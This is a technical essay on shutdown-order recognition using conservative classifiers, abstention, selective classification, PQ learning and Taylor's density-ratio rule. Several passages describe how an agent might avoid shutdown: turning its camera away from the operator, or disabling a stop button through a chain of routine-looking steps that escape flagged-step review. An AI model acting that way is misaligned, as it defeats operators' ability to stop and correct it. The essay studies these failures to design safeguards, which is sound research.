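A poisonous burrito is much worse than a good one the AI overlooks, so it makes sense to define "burrito" narrowly. It is less obvious that "order" should be defined narrowly. An agent with a narrow concept of an order will rarely stop for an intruder or a rock, but it will also keep working when its operator gives a real order in an unusual way.

The agent could instead draw a narrow boundary around "no order", working only in states that resemble ordinary operation and treating everything else as an order. It could also draw both boundaries narrowly and abstain in states outside both. The table shows the result of each choice after the drills, if each narrow boundary contains only the state seen in training.

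| Narrow boundary around | Missed orders | False orders | Abstains in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "order" | 001, 011, 101 | none | none |
| "no order" | none | 010, 100, 110 | none |
| both | none | none | 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 |

If missed orders are the more serious mistake, the second row is better. Applying the burrito advice directly to "shutdown order" gives the first row, which includes the operator standing in front of the machine in 001. The practical drawback of the second row is that the agent will stop whenever something new happens, and new things happen all the time.

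The learner in the third row makes no mistakes but gives an answer for only two of the eight states. The KWIK learner does the same after the drills, because its five rules disagree on the other six states. The two learners differ in how much they learn from further labels.

Suppose each narrow boundary is a rule that fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest. After the drills, "order" requires all three features to be 1 and "no order" requires all three to be 0. The operator then supplies the same two labels as in the previous section, "order" for 101 and "no order" for 100. The first boundary widens to B = 1 and V = 1, with M free. The second widens to M = 0 and V = 0, with B free. Each boundary now contains two states, so this learner still abstains on the other four: 001, 010, 011 and 110. The KWIK learner has eliminated every rule except V, so it answers all eight correctly.

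The narrow learner would have learned more from more varied examples. If the operator had labelled 001 "order" and 110 "no order", the learner's boundaries would have widened to V = 1 and V = 0, and it too would have answered every state. This suggests that drills should vary everything that doesn't affect an order's validity. An operator who always presses the button, sends the message and confirms gives the narrow learner almost nothing to generalise from.

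The KWIK learner got further because it started with a list of five rules that included the right one. Without V on the list, it would return "no order" in 001 straight after the drills, while the narrow learner would still abstain. But the narrow learner also relies on an assumption, that a state is an order if it has every feature value shared by all the known orders. If the true rule were "B or M" and the operator labelled 100 and 010 as orders, these examples and 111 would share no feature value, so the "order" boundary would widen to include every state, even 000. The overlap with "no order" would at least show that something was wrong.

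A narrow boundary is also more likely to exclude real orders as the agent records more about the world. If all the drills took place between 15 and 25 degrees, a narrow "order" boundary that includes temperature will exclude an order given at 35 degrees. The room might be that hot because of a fire, which would be a good reason to order a shutdown. The agent would abstain if its "no order" boundary were also narrow, and would otherwise miss the order.

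### Is this just a penalty on false positives?

Commenters on Yudkowsky's entry asked whether he was describing anything new. Standard methods can already make one kind of error count more than the other. One commenter wrote the proposal as a loss function, the quantity that a learner tries to minimise in training:

loss = 100(1 − λ) · (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) · (false negative rate) + λ · (complexity penalty)

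Here a false positive carries 100 times the penalty of a false negative, and λ sets the weight given to simplicity. The commenter thought any remaining difference would have to come from ambiguity detection and KWIK learning.

Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so the description doesn't explain how to do it. The training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, and so contain too little information to settle what the user meant. In that case, he wants the AI to stay very close to the positive examples.

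Yudkowsky's own number example shows that he is right about the loss function. All four rules classify the seven numbers perfectly, so both error rates are zero for each rule, and multiplying zero by 100 changes nothing. The learner therefore chooses by the complexity penalty alone and picks "all odd numbers", the rule he wanted to avoid. The five shutdown rules also fit the drills perfectly, so no penalty on errors in the drills, however large, can help choose between them.

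*Open-Category Classification*, a forum post on classifiers that can answer "unknown", proposes adding a penalty on volume to the loss. Volume here is the share of the input space that the classifier assigns to any known class, whether or not the training data contain examples there. The four rules accept 14, 9, 7 and 4 of the whole numbers from 1 to 28, so the penalty separates them. The weights on volume and complexity then determine which rule the learner selects, so the designer must again decide how to trade one against the other.

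The post reports no experiments, and measuring the volume is a serious obstacle. A decision tree makes this easy because one can count the inputs that lead to each answer, but nobody can check every possible colour image. The form of the penalty also matters. One commenter suggested multiplying the error by the volume, then noticed that a classifier could reduce this loss to zero by calling everything unknown.

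For a shutdown concept, the penalty needs to cover both labels. Penalizing only the volume labeled "order" would encourage the learner to return "no order" everywhere else, and so to miss orders. If both labels are penalized, the learner can return ⊥ for unfamiliar states.

Another commenter suggested that adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from inputs altered to fool it, may already produce more conservative boundaries. Taylor and colleagues don't think this resolves the problem, because people have to label many weird examples, which may be hard to judge, and other examples will still fool the trained network.

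Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether designers need to build in narrowness at all. In *To me, the most natural way...* (2016), he proposed that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky replied that this could still produce an extreme object. If the negative examples were stale and the positive ones fresh, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and make a burrito fresher than any a person has eaten. He accepted that a hypothesis such as "a burrito can't be too fresh" might prevent this, if the AI considered it. He also worried that an AI with a model of human judgement might make a strange object whose appearance convinces people that it is a burrito.

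In a second comment, *It seems critical to distin...*, Christiano (2016) argued that the learner can work out conservatism for itself if a judge can check its output. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn and the judge rewards only real burritos, the learner does well by making things that are definitely burritos. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with and that knew about every poison. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. If it checked 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as many resources on each check as the AI used to make each burrito.

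This argument seems to fit shutdown better than burritos, because operators usually know whether they have given an order. But occasional checks teach the learner to be careful only if they include states where carelessness leads to a mistake, so a judge who checks only drills will reward all five rules equally.

### Searching for odd cases inside the boundary

Yudkowsky is himself unsure that a conservative boundary would withstand a powerful optimiser. Even a simple, narrow concept may contain a few dangerous instances, and an optimiser may find them if it searches the whole concept for the instance that scores best on some other criterion. One early proposal for aligning AI was to train it to produce smiling faces. Yudkowsky worried that the AI would fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, because it could make more of those. A narrow concept might include only smiles on real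 people who feel pleasure. That is closer to what the designers wanted, but an AI could satisfy it by giving everyone heroin.

A mistake that is rare in the training data can become common once someone has a reason to seek it out. Sharma and Sun study this with classifiers whose subjects can change in response to them, such as students who study harder to reach a school's published cutoff. Each rejected subject moves to an accepted point if it can reach one. If that point is a false positive, more and more subjects may exploit it.

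The proof that a least consistent rule matters applies directly to the five shutdown rules. Suppose half of all cases start in 000 and half in 111, and somebody in 000 who wants to stop the agent can create any state. That person creates 110 if the learner has chosen "B and M" and the true rule is V, or 001 if those two rules are swapped. Each of the five rules accepts some state that is a false order under another rule that fits the drills. A learner with no errors on the drills can therefore be wrong half the time in use.

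The closure, which accepts only 111, is safe from this attack. Sharma and Sun also don't count a wrong rejection as an error if the rejected subject can move to a point that is correctly accepted. Similarly, an operator whose unusual order goes unrecognised can often repeat it in the standard way. In 001, however, neither the button nor the network works, so the operator has no standard way to repeat the order.

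The agent itself may be a more dangerous optimiser than any intruder. Its plans affect which states it will meet, and the agents that Soares and colleagues studied have an incentive to avoid shutdown. Such an agent would look for states in which the operator has ordered it to stop but its shutdown concept returns "no order". Drawing the "no order" boundary narrowly leaves fewer such states, but the agent might still turn its camera away from the operator so that its inputs look like ordinary operation. Arbital recommends drawing the boundary around the causes of what the AI senses, as its world model represents them, because two burritos can produce identical images when only one is poisonous. This would help with the camera only if the agent's model still represented the operator standing out of view.

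*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a more formal reason for concern. It examines a common safeguard in which an AI system pursues reward but is penalised for departing from a trusted person's behaviour, as predicted by a learned imitator. If the imitator weighs many hypotheses about what the person would do, the system can exploit strange actions that the imitator is not confident enough to rule out. The paper summarises this safeguard as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". This counts somewhat against Christiano's hope that a good probability distribution would be enough.

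The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator that asks for help, which changes the principle to "Don't do anything I might never do". If the imitator is set to be cautious enough, the resulting constraint is provably at least as strong as one based on the trusted person's actual behaviour. The drawbacks are that no available course of action may be close enough to the imitator, and that humans may have to keep supervising.

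Taylor and colleagues discuss another response, making the agent search less hard. A *quantiliser* chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions, ranked by how likely they are to succeed. If an ordinary random choice would exploit a loophole one time in a million, the quantiliser does so at most one time in 10,000, because even if the top 1% contains every bad action, choosing from it makes them only 100 times as likely. It is hard to find a way of choosing random actions that is safe to begin with and whose top 1% is still good enough to do the job.

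### Conservative plans and flagged steps

Yudkowsky extends the idea from concepts to plans. A conservative planner prefers methods that resemble those people already use or have approved. It would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, even if it could build one with nanomachines. If it had watched human players run around in a game, it would stay on the ground when moving a box across a room, even if it could fly.

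*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) constructs an idealised agent of this kind. Its designers can make it as likely as they like that the agent will avoid causing any unprecedented event of a specified level of complexity. They don't have to define which events are bad, and the agent still does at least as well as a human mentor. In principle, the agent could avoid events such as "the agent kept working after a valid order", if that had never happened before. However, the paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, and the construction is tractable only with very simple models of the world.

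Yudkowsky suggests that when the best available plan is unusual, the AI could flag the unusual steps and ask the user to check them before it acts. This is a useful addition to a shutdown concept, since a plan with the step "disconnect the stop button" ought to be flagged even if the agent's goal gives it a good reason to take that step. He also proposes flagging any option that is the *only* conservative one with some special property the optimiser is selecting for, because such an option is suspicious. He recognises that this could cause strange problems, since every planned event is special at least in that the AI planned it.

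To flag unusual steps, the agent needs a concept of an ordinary step, and an optimiser can still exploit that concept's boundary by searching for harmful plans whose steps all fall inside it. Suppose the agent moves its work to a cheaper data centre, closes its old account and lets the supplier take back the old machines. Companies routinely do all of these things. If the stop button was wired to the old machines, the plan has disabled it, and a user who checks only flagged steps won't notice because none of the steps were unusual.

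## Selective classification: trading coverage for accuracy

KWIK learners and conservative boundaries are designed to rule out wrong labels altogether. Most engineers accept some wrong labels and want to know how many they can avoid by leaving the hardest inputs to a person, which is the trade-off that the theory of selective classification describes.

A *selective classifier* has two parts. The first, f, gives a label for every input. The second, g, decides whether to release the label: if g(x) = 1 the output is f(x), and if g(x) = 0 it is ⊥. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measure the result by two quantities:

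coverage = Pr[g(x) = 1]

selective error = Pr[f(x) ≠ y | g(x) = 1]

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Khani and colleagues' query translator, for example, had 59% coverage for complete queries and zero selective error on its test. Both measures are averages over a distribution of inputs, and most of the theory assumes that this distribution is the same in training and in use.

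### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques. He assumed that the machine can compute the probability of each character from its scanner's signal. If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of t, the machine minimizes its expected penalty by abstaining whenever the probability that its best label is wrong exceeds t.

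The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a missed order, 10 for a false order and 1 for a question to the operator, and let p be the probability that the state contains an order. Returning "no order" has an expected penalty of 1,000p, which is less than 1 only if p is under 0.001. Returning "order" has an expected penalty of 10(1 − p), which is less than 1 only if p is over 0.9. Between those values the agent should ask. The KWIK learner that correctly estimated p as 0.6 but had no rule for what to do next should therefore ask. If the operator is hard to reach and the penalty for a question rises to 5, the learner should instead return "order" and stop, which has an expected penalty of 4.

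The designer can also set the goal without assigning a penalty to asking a question. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a model in which the designer sets a maximum selective error and then looks for the classifier with the greatest coverage within that limit.

This method is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Chow's follow-up paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that one can calculate an optimal system's error rate from its rejections alone, without labels. If the designer lowers t slightly, the newly rejected inputs have an error probability of almost exactly t, so adding up the errors removed at each small step gives the total error. But a learner that is certain of rule B after the drills will put p at 0 in state 001, where the operator gives the order in person. It will return "no order", and the same calculation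 will give an error rate of zero.

Modern classifiers usually compute a confidence score and abstain when the score falls below a threshold. How well this works depends on how the scores rank the inputs. A classifier that is right about 90% of all inputs could answer only those and make no errors, if its scores put every correct answer above every wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the shortfall from this ideal into five parts: labels that are inherently unpredictable, a hypothesis class too weak to fit the true rule, bad ranking, too little data, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. The paper also shows why calibration, a popular remedy, does little. Most calibration methods adjust the scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, but they leave the order of the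 scores almost unchanged. If a learner is as confident in 001 as in ordinary operation, rescaling its confidence will still give the two states the same score.

### Zero error when the labels have no noise

El-Yaniv and Wiener assume realizability and noise-free labels. Their classifier abstains on any input to which rules in the version space assign different labels, rather than using confidence scores. The enumeration algorithm abstains under the same condition, so the selective error is again zero, but here the learner gets all its labels at the start, in a random sample of m training inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove, as Khani and colleagues did for their system, that no other strategy with guaranteed zero error has greater coverage.

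How much coverage is left? For a finite hypothesis class H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · (|H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

The proof bounds the chance that training leaves a group of rules that disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of inputs. All the rules in such a group can remain only if all m training inputs fall where they agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. H has at most 2^|H| such groups, so the chance that any of them remains in full is at most 2^|H| · (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

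With the five shutdown rules and 1,000 random training states, the learner will answer at least 99.3% of future states, with 95% confidence. The bound on the share of states left unanswered grows with |H|, whereas the usual bound on the error of a learner that always answers grows only with the logarithm of |H|. This makes a large difference for the secret code of 20 binary digits, which has 1,048,576 possible rules. A learner that may guess needs only about 1,700 random examples for 99% accuracy, while the zero-error strategy needs about 73 million to guarantee 99% coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the coverage bound is tight up to constant factors, using a class much like the secret code.

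For infinite classes, coverage may be zero. In one deliberately difficult example, the inputs lie along two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. After any finite number of labels, the lines that still fit the data all agree only within a polygon on each side. Each polygon meets its arc only at its corners, which are points the learner has already seen, so the learner can answer only for those points. If the inputs instead come from a finite mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters), the same strategy's coverage approaches 100% as the sample grows. The strategy is also easy to run for linear rules. To decide about an input x, the learner adds x to its training data labelled "order" and checks whether a linear rule still fits, then does the same with "no order". If both fit, it abstains.

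*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that a learner can match the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, even when no rule in the class is perfect. Under certain conditions, the share of inputs it has to reject shrinks to zero. The exact strategy is computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it.

Under realizability, the 2010 guarantee of zero error survives any distribution shift because it holds for each input separately. The coverage bound can fail after a shift because it depends on the training distribution. If a learner trains on drills that contain only 000 and 111, its coverage under the formula is 100%, since it can answer every state the drills produce, but in use it will abstain on the other six states.

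### One unusual order in 100,000 states

Few designers will have a version space they can search, so in practice they will probably have only a classifier's average accuracy, such as 99.9%. That average is very little evidence of how accurately the classifier handles shutdown orders.

Suppose the operator gives an order in an unusual way in one state out of 100,000, or 10 in a million. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors in a million states, so it could miss all 10 of these orders. Even a classifier with 99.999% accuracy could miss them all if it made no other errors. Guaranteeing that a classifier catches at least half of them would require an overall error rate of at most one in 200,000.

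Abstaining doesn't change this arithmetic much. If the classifier passes 1% of states to the operator and classifies 99.9% of the rest correctly, it can still make 990 errors in a million states. Asking the operator helps only if the unusual orders are among the states passed on, which depends on how the classifier ranks states. Chow's rule avoids this problem because it weighs the consequences separately in each state. But a learner has to estimate p from examples, and a random sample of 10,000 training states has about a 90% chance of containing no unusual order.

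Operators could instead measure the rate of missed orders among unusual orders alone. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 1%, they would need to observe about 300 unusual orders without a miss. If one state in 100,000 contains an unusual order, that takes about 30 million states, or nearly a year for an agent that checks one state every second. Staging unusual orders is much quicker and worth doing, but operators can only stage the ones they have thought of.

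### PQ learning

Everything about coverage and average error so far assumes that inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Beyond Perturbations*. They write P for the distribution of training inputs and Q for the distribution of inputs in use, and let Q be anything. One of their examples is a classifier trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans, which then receives scans of patients with COVID-19. Another is a detector of explicit images facing spammers who keep inventing new distortions.

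A classifier that must always answer can't have a guarantee here, because Q may consist entirely of inputs unlike any in training. Allowing it to abstain isn't enough if the learner must choose in advance when to do so. A classifier that answers most inputs will usually get some wrong, and an adversary who finds one of these can submit it repeatedly. So Goldwasser and colleagues also give the learner a sample of unlabelled inputs from Q. The learner can then notice a thousand near copies of one input, which are suspicious as a group even if each looks ordinary.

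The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to label. It succeeds if

Pr over P [x ∉ S] + Pr over Q [h(x) ≠ f(x) and x ∈ S] ≤ ε

where f is the true rule. The first term is the rejection rate on P and the second is the error rate on Q. A *PQ learner* achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ for every P, every Q and every f in the hypothesis class. (The error rate here is a share of all inputs from Q. Selective error is a share of the answers only, so it can be much higher if the learner rejects most of Q.)

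The limit on rejections applies to the training distribution, P, because no limit can be guaranteed on Q. If Q has nothing in common with P, the learner may be right to reject all of it. The limit on P keeps the learner from abstaining too often on familiar inputs. The rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event), so a small shift causes few extra rejections.

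In the simplest case, each input is a single number. Suppose a state contains an order when the voltage on a stop line is in some unknown range, and training includes orders at 4 and 5 volts and non-orders at 2 and 8. The learner can return "order" from 4 to 5, return "no order" at 2 and below or at 8 and above, and abstain in the two gaps. It makes no errors. If training contains no orders, the range could lie in any gap between two neighbouring non-orders. The learner then abstains in every gap that contains more than k of the new inputs and returns "no order" everywhere else. The true range fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on the new inputs, all of them missed orders.

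### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the PQ learner from Goldwasser and colleagues, works for any class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

1. Choose the rule h that makes the fewest errors on the labelled training inputs. If the true rule is in the class and the labels are correct, h makes none.
2. Let S contain every input.
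3. Search the class for the rule c with the highest score. The score is the share of the new inputs that are in S and on which c disagrees with h, minus Λ times the share of training inputs on which c disagrees with h.
4. If the highest score is at most ε, stop. Label inputs in S with h and return ⊥ for all others.
5. Otherwise remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 3.

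In the noise-free case, Λ is n + 1. The penalty for a single disagreement on the training inputs is then larger than the gain from disagreeing on every new input, so c always fits the training data.

Suppose the rules are again the five shutdown rules, the training data comes from the drills, h is B, and ε = 1%. The new batch has 1,000 states: 960 of ordinary operation (000), 25 in which the operator gives the order in person while the button and network are dead (001), and 15 replayed stop messages (010). V disagrees with B on the 25 orders, so it scores 2.5%. M and "B or M" disagree with B on the 15 replays and score 1.5%, and "B and M" scores 0. Rejectron therefore picks V and rejects every state on which V and B disagree. In the second round, M and "B or M" still score 1.5%, and picking either one removes the replays. In the third round, no rule disagrees with B on any remaining state,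 so the algorithm stops. It has labelled 960 states correctly and returned ⊥ for 40.

The proof that errors are rare assumes that the true rule, f, is among the candidates. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs in S, f would disagree with h on those inputs and on none of the training inputs. f would then score more than ε, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejections on P are rare because every c agrees with h on all the training inputs, so the algorithm never rejects them. Further inputs from P are unlikely to be very different. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which keeps S simple enough for the argument to work.

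The limit on errors in the batch holds even against an adversary who knows f, h and the algorithm before choosing the inputs. But it permits a share ε of errors, so the learner can misclassify every order if orders are rare enough. If the batch had contained 8 orders given in person instead of 25, V would have scored 0.8%, and Rejectron would have kept those states in S and returned "no order" for all 8. Setting ε below one in 1,000 would prevent this, because a single disagreement would then trigger a rejection. But the learner would abstain on every state in the batch where some surviving rule disagreed with h, much as El-Yaniv and Wiener's does, and the theorem would no longer limit how many familiar states it rejects.

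The figures are worse for future inputs from Q. The five rules have a VC dimension of 2, so the general theorem needs about 2.5 million labelled states, and as many unlabelled ones, to guarantee with 95% confidence an error rate of at most 2% on Q and a rejection rate of at most 1% on P. For an error rate of one in 100,000, it needs about 20 trillion of each. These are worst-case bounds, and a class of five rules surely needs far fewer. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of the two rates cannot fall faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times as much data.

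They tested a simplified version, which trains one classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, on handwritten letters. The training data were eight lower-case letters. In one test, an adversary found a misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 nearly identical copies. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that does not use the new inputs, had an error rate of 77% on this test, but only 0.8% on another test where the new inputs were capital letters. The simplified algorithm kept both errors and rejections low in both tests.

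### What Rejectron needs

The learner has to see a sample of the new inputs before it can decide which to reject. This is fine for an image service that reviews its uploads every night, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that recognising a new disease in last month's scans is still valuable. It is much less useful to an operator who wants the agent to stop now. An agent could run Rejectron on yesterday's states and learn that some were ambiguous, but by then it would have ignored any orders they contained. It could also collect a sample during a supervised trial and apply the resulting S from then on. That works while Q stays the same, but a new kind of order changes Q. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder problem in which inputs arrive one at a time.

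The true rule also has to stay the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a change in the law on explicit images would break this assumption. A change in who is entitled to stop the agent would also break it.

Finally, the true rule has to be in the hypothesis class. Suppose instead that the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η on both P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which no learner can guarantee that the expected sum of its error rate on Q and its rejection rate on P is below √(η/8). If η is 0.1%, this limit is about 1.1%. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the best rule would have to be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. Rejectron's own bounds are weaker still. Even with unlimited data and η known in advance, the bounds for η = 0.1% are about 9% for errors and 18% for rejections.

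Random labeling errors by the operator do less damage than a class that lacks the true rule. If the true rule is in the class and the chance of a wrong label is always below one half, the learner can first use a much larger set of examples to correct the labels and then run Rejectron as before.

### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

Step 3 of Rejectron hides a difficult computation, since it has to find the best-scoring rule in the entire class. This is easy for five rules, but for many natural classes nobody knows an efficient method. Partly for this reason, researchers introduced a coarser task called *testable learning with distribution shift*, or TDS learning. A TDS learner gets the same data as a PQ learner and either accepts or refuses the new distribution as a whole. If it accepts, it must output a rule with an error rate of at most ε on Q. If Q is the same as P, it must accept.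 (Both conditions hold with high probability.)

Operators could use a test like this before moving an agent to a new site. They would collect unlabelled states there and run the test to find out whether the old shutdown concept will do or whether they need new labels. Even if the test accepts, ε is an average error, so the concept could still misclassify many of the states that contain shutdown orders if those states are rare.

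Early TDS learners were efficient when the training data had a convenient shape, such as a Gaussian. They compared simple statistics of the old and new inputs, such as averages and correlations, and could refuse an entire batch because of a tiny shift. Goel, Shetty and colleagues fixed this in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) by removing outliers first. Their method looks for regions where nearly all the inputs are foreign to the training distribution and discards those regions, so it loses few familiar inputs. The resulting TDS learners tolerate a shift of roughly ε. The same technique gave the first efficient PQ learners for several standard classes, again for training data with a convenient shape.

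Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training distribution, refusing a whole batch (TDS learning) is not much easier than picking out the bad inputs one by one (PQ learning). They show how to turn any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner. Researchers already knew that TDS learning is no harder than PQ learning.

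If the TDS learner accepts, its rule is accurate on Q, so the PQ learner can answer everything. If it refuses, it has distinguished P from Q using m inputs. If we start with m inputs from P, which it would accept, and replace them one at a time with inputs from Q, it refuses by the last swap, so at least one swap must have changed its probability of accepting by roughly 1/m. That swap yields a test that distinguishes a single input from P from a single input from Q slightly better than chance.

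The rest of the proof combines many such weak tests, using them to divide the inputs into regions and running the TDS learner again inside each one. The division continues until every region is of one of three kinds:

- The TDS learner accepts it, and the PQ learner uses the rule it outputs there.
- Nearly all of its inputs come from Q, and the PQ learner abstains.
- Nearly all of its inputs come from P, and any label will do, because few inputs in use will fall there.

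Learning conjunctions in the PQ model is at least as hard as learning rules of the form "all of these features, or all of those, or all of those" from random examples, a problem that has been open for decades. By the equivalence, a learner that only has to accept or refuse a whole batch faces the same obstacle. Conjunctions were also hard for KWIK learners, but because they required too many questions rather than too much computing time.

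Klivans and colleagues find one way round it for *halfspaces*, rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives any data from Q. The learner can use these labels to estimate the weights closely. It then labels only inputs far enough from the estimated threshold that small errors in the weights don't matter. It transforms the remaining training inputs to move more of them away from the threshold, and repeats the process until few are left. For a shutdown concept, operators would have to label states that the learner has made up. Some of these may raise the "weird" questions that jessicat warned about, such as whether pressing a button 40% of the way down, with half a signature on the stop message, counts as an order.

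## Rejecting inputs that were rare in training: Taylor's conservative classifiers

KWIK and PQ learners both look for disagreement among the rules in a hypothesis class, so they can miss a problem if the true rule isn't in the class. Jessica Taylor, first author on the MIRI proposal, worked out a method for abstaining that needs no hypothesis class. The agent abstains mostly in states that are likely to be much more common in deployment than they were in training.

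### Deriving the rule

Suppose a designer has already trained a classifier, of any kind, on states from a known distribution p_train. Relying on the classifier in state x has an expected cost c(x), which is high if it is likely to miss an order there. Nobody knows c(x) for each state, but tests show that it averages at most 1 over the training distribution. Abstaining always costs k. The agent also has a prediction, p_test, of what the next state will be. It has to choose π(x), the probability that it will use the classifier if the next state turns out to be x. Its expected cost is

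k · E_test[1 − π(x)] + E_test[π(x) · c(x)]

The first term is the cost of questions and the second is the cost of bad labels. Taylor looks for the π that does best against the worst possible c. An adversary who chooses c will put all the cost on a single state. Because the average over training can't exceed 1, the cost in that state can be as high as 1/p_train(x), and the second term becomes p_test(x)·π(x)/p_train(x). To keep this at or below some limit d whichever state the adversary picks, the agent needs π(x) ≤ d·p_train(x)/p_test(x) for every x. Since questions are expensive, it should use the classifier as often as the limit allows:

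π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x)/p_test(x)}

Its worst-case cost is then

k · E_test[max{0, 1 − d · p_train(x)/p_test(x)}] + d

and it picks the d that makes this smallest. A larger d means fewer questions and more exposure to bad labels.

The quantiliser is based on the same argument, applied to actions instead of states. Here, the agent relies on the classifier in any state at most d times as often as that state occurred in training.

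If a state has zero probability in training, π is 0 and the agent always abstains. After the drills in the B, M, V example, it would therefore return ⊥ in all six unseen states, even if nobody had thought of rule V, whereas enumeration without V returns "no order" to the operator in 001.

### A worked case

Suppose an agent trained at a well-run site is about to move to one where the equipment often fails. There are three kinds of state, and the last two columns give the probability that the agent uses its classifier.

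| Kind of state | p_train | p_test | p_test / p_train | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything works | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| network down | 0.099 | 0.3 | 3.03 | 0.22 | 1 |
| button and network both dead | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0067 | 0.03 |

We can find the best d by raising it from zero. Each unit of d adds 1 to the cost of bad labels but saves k times the total training probability of the kinds of state where the agent still sometimes abstains. At first that is all three kinds, so with k = 5 each unit saves 5. Once d reaches 0.667, the agent always uses the classifier when everything works. The other two kinds have a total training probability of only 0.1, so each further unit would save 0.5, less than the 1 it adds. The best d is therefore 0.667, and the worst-case cost is 2.33, of which 1.67 comes from asking questions. Always asking would cost 5, and never asking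 could cost 100.

With k = 20, raising d beyond 0.667 saves 2 per unit, so d rises to 3.03. It stops there because only the third kind is left, and raising it further would save just 0.02 per unit. The worst-case cost is now 4.97.

The states are as unfamiliar as before, but the agent now asks about them much less often. It never asks when only the network is down. When the button is dead too, it relies on its classifier once in 33 times instead of once in 150. If k is above 1,000, it never asks about any of the three kinds. In general, the states in which it ever abstains make up at most 1/k of the training distribution. An operator who is busy, and so more disruptive to interrupt, gets fewer warnings, and operators are likely to be busiest when equipment is failing.

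A better classifier has the same effect, since k is measured in units of the classifier's average penalty. The earlier penalties were 1,000 for a missed order and 1 for a question. A classifier that misses an order in one training state out of 10,000, and makes no other errors, has an average penalty of 0.1, so k is 10. If it misses an order in only one state out of 100,000, k is 100.

That is reasonable if the average is right, but a random sample will probably contain none of the unusual orders that occur in one state out of 100,000. If the loss from missing such an order is 1,000,000 and the classifier misses them all, these states alone add 10 to an average loss that is supposed to be at most 1.

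### Weaknesses that Taylor lists

One defect Taylor acknowledged is that the agent has some chance of using the classifier in any state that has nonzero probability in training, however strange the state is. An intruder who wants a particular wrong label could keep recreating the same odd state. If the chance of getting an answer is 0.0067 per attempt and the agent doesn't change its prediction, he has an even chance of getting one within 104 attempts. Randomising makes sense against an adversary who has to fix the costs in advance, but Taylor found the randomising somewhat worrying and thought it pointed to a flaw in the approach.

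The prediction also has to be accurate. Suppose the agent expects the new site to be just like the old one. Then p_test equals p_train, the best d is 1 for any k above 1, and the agent never abstains. It calculates a worst-case cost of 1, but if the true frequencies are those in the table, the worst-case cost is 100. Taylor suggested that the agent could consult many predictors and prepare for the worst case among their predictions, which works if at least one predictor is accurate.

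*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much of the existing work assumes that the ratio of the two densities is either bounded or known exactly, and that both assumptions frequently fail in practice. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a procedure that either certifies a selective classifier's error rate in use or issues no certificate. The procedure assumes a bounded ratio, with no state more than B times as common in use as in training, which excludes any state that training could never produce.

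For a run of many states, Taylor replaces p_test(x) in her bound with the number of times x is likely to occur, which assumes that the harms from separate errors add up. But errors that are harmless one at a time can be disastrous together. Discussing quantilisers, Taylor imagined a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records the trades as 1s and 0s and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. No single trade does any damage, but the program could. With shutdown, one missed order may do little harm because the operator can repeat it, but a classifier that misses an order once will probably miss the repeats too.

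The analysis also leaves out agents whose choices affect which states they meet later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions, but its learner needs recordings of an expert acting in the new environment.

### Timestamps and other details

If a state's description includes the date and time, every future state is new, so its training probability is zero and the agent always abstains. Taylor noticed this problem and hoped that further constraints on the classifier might solve it.

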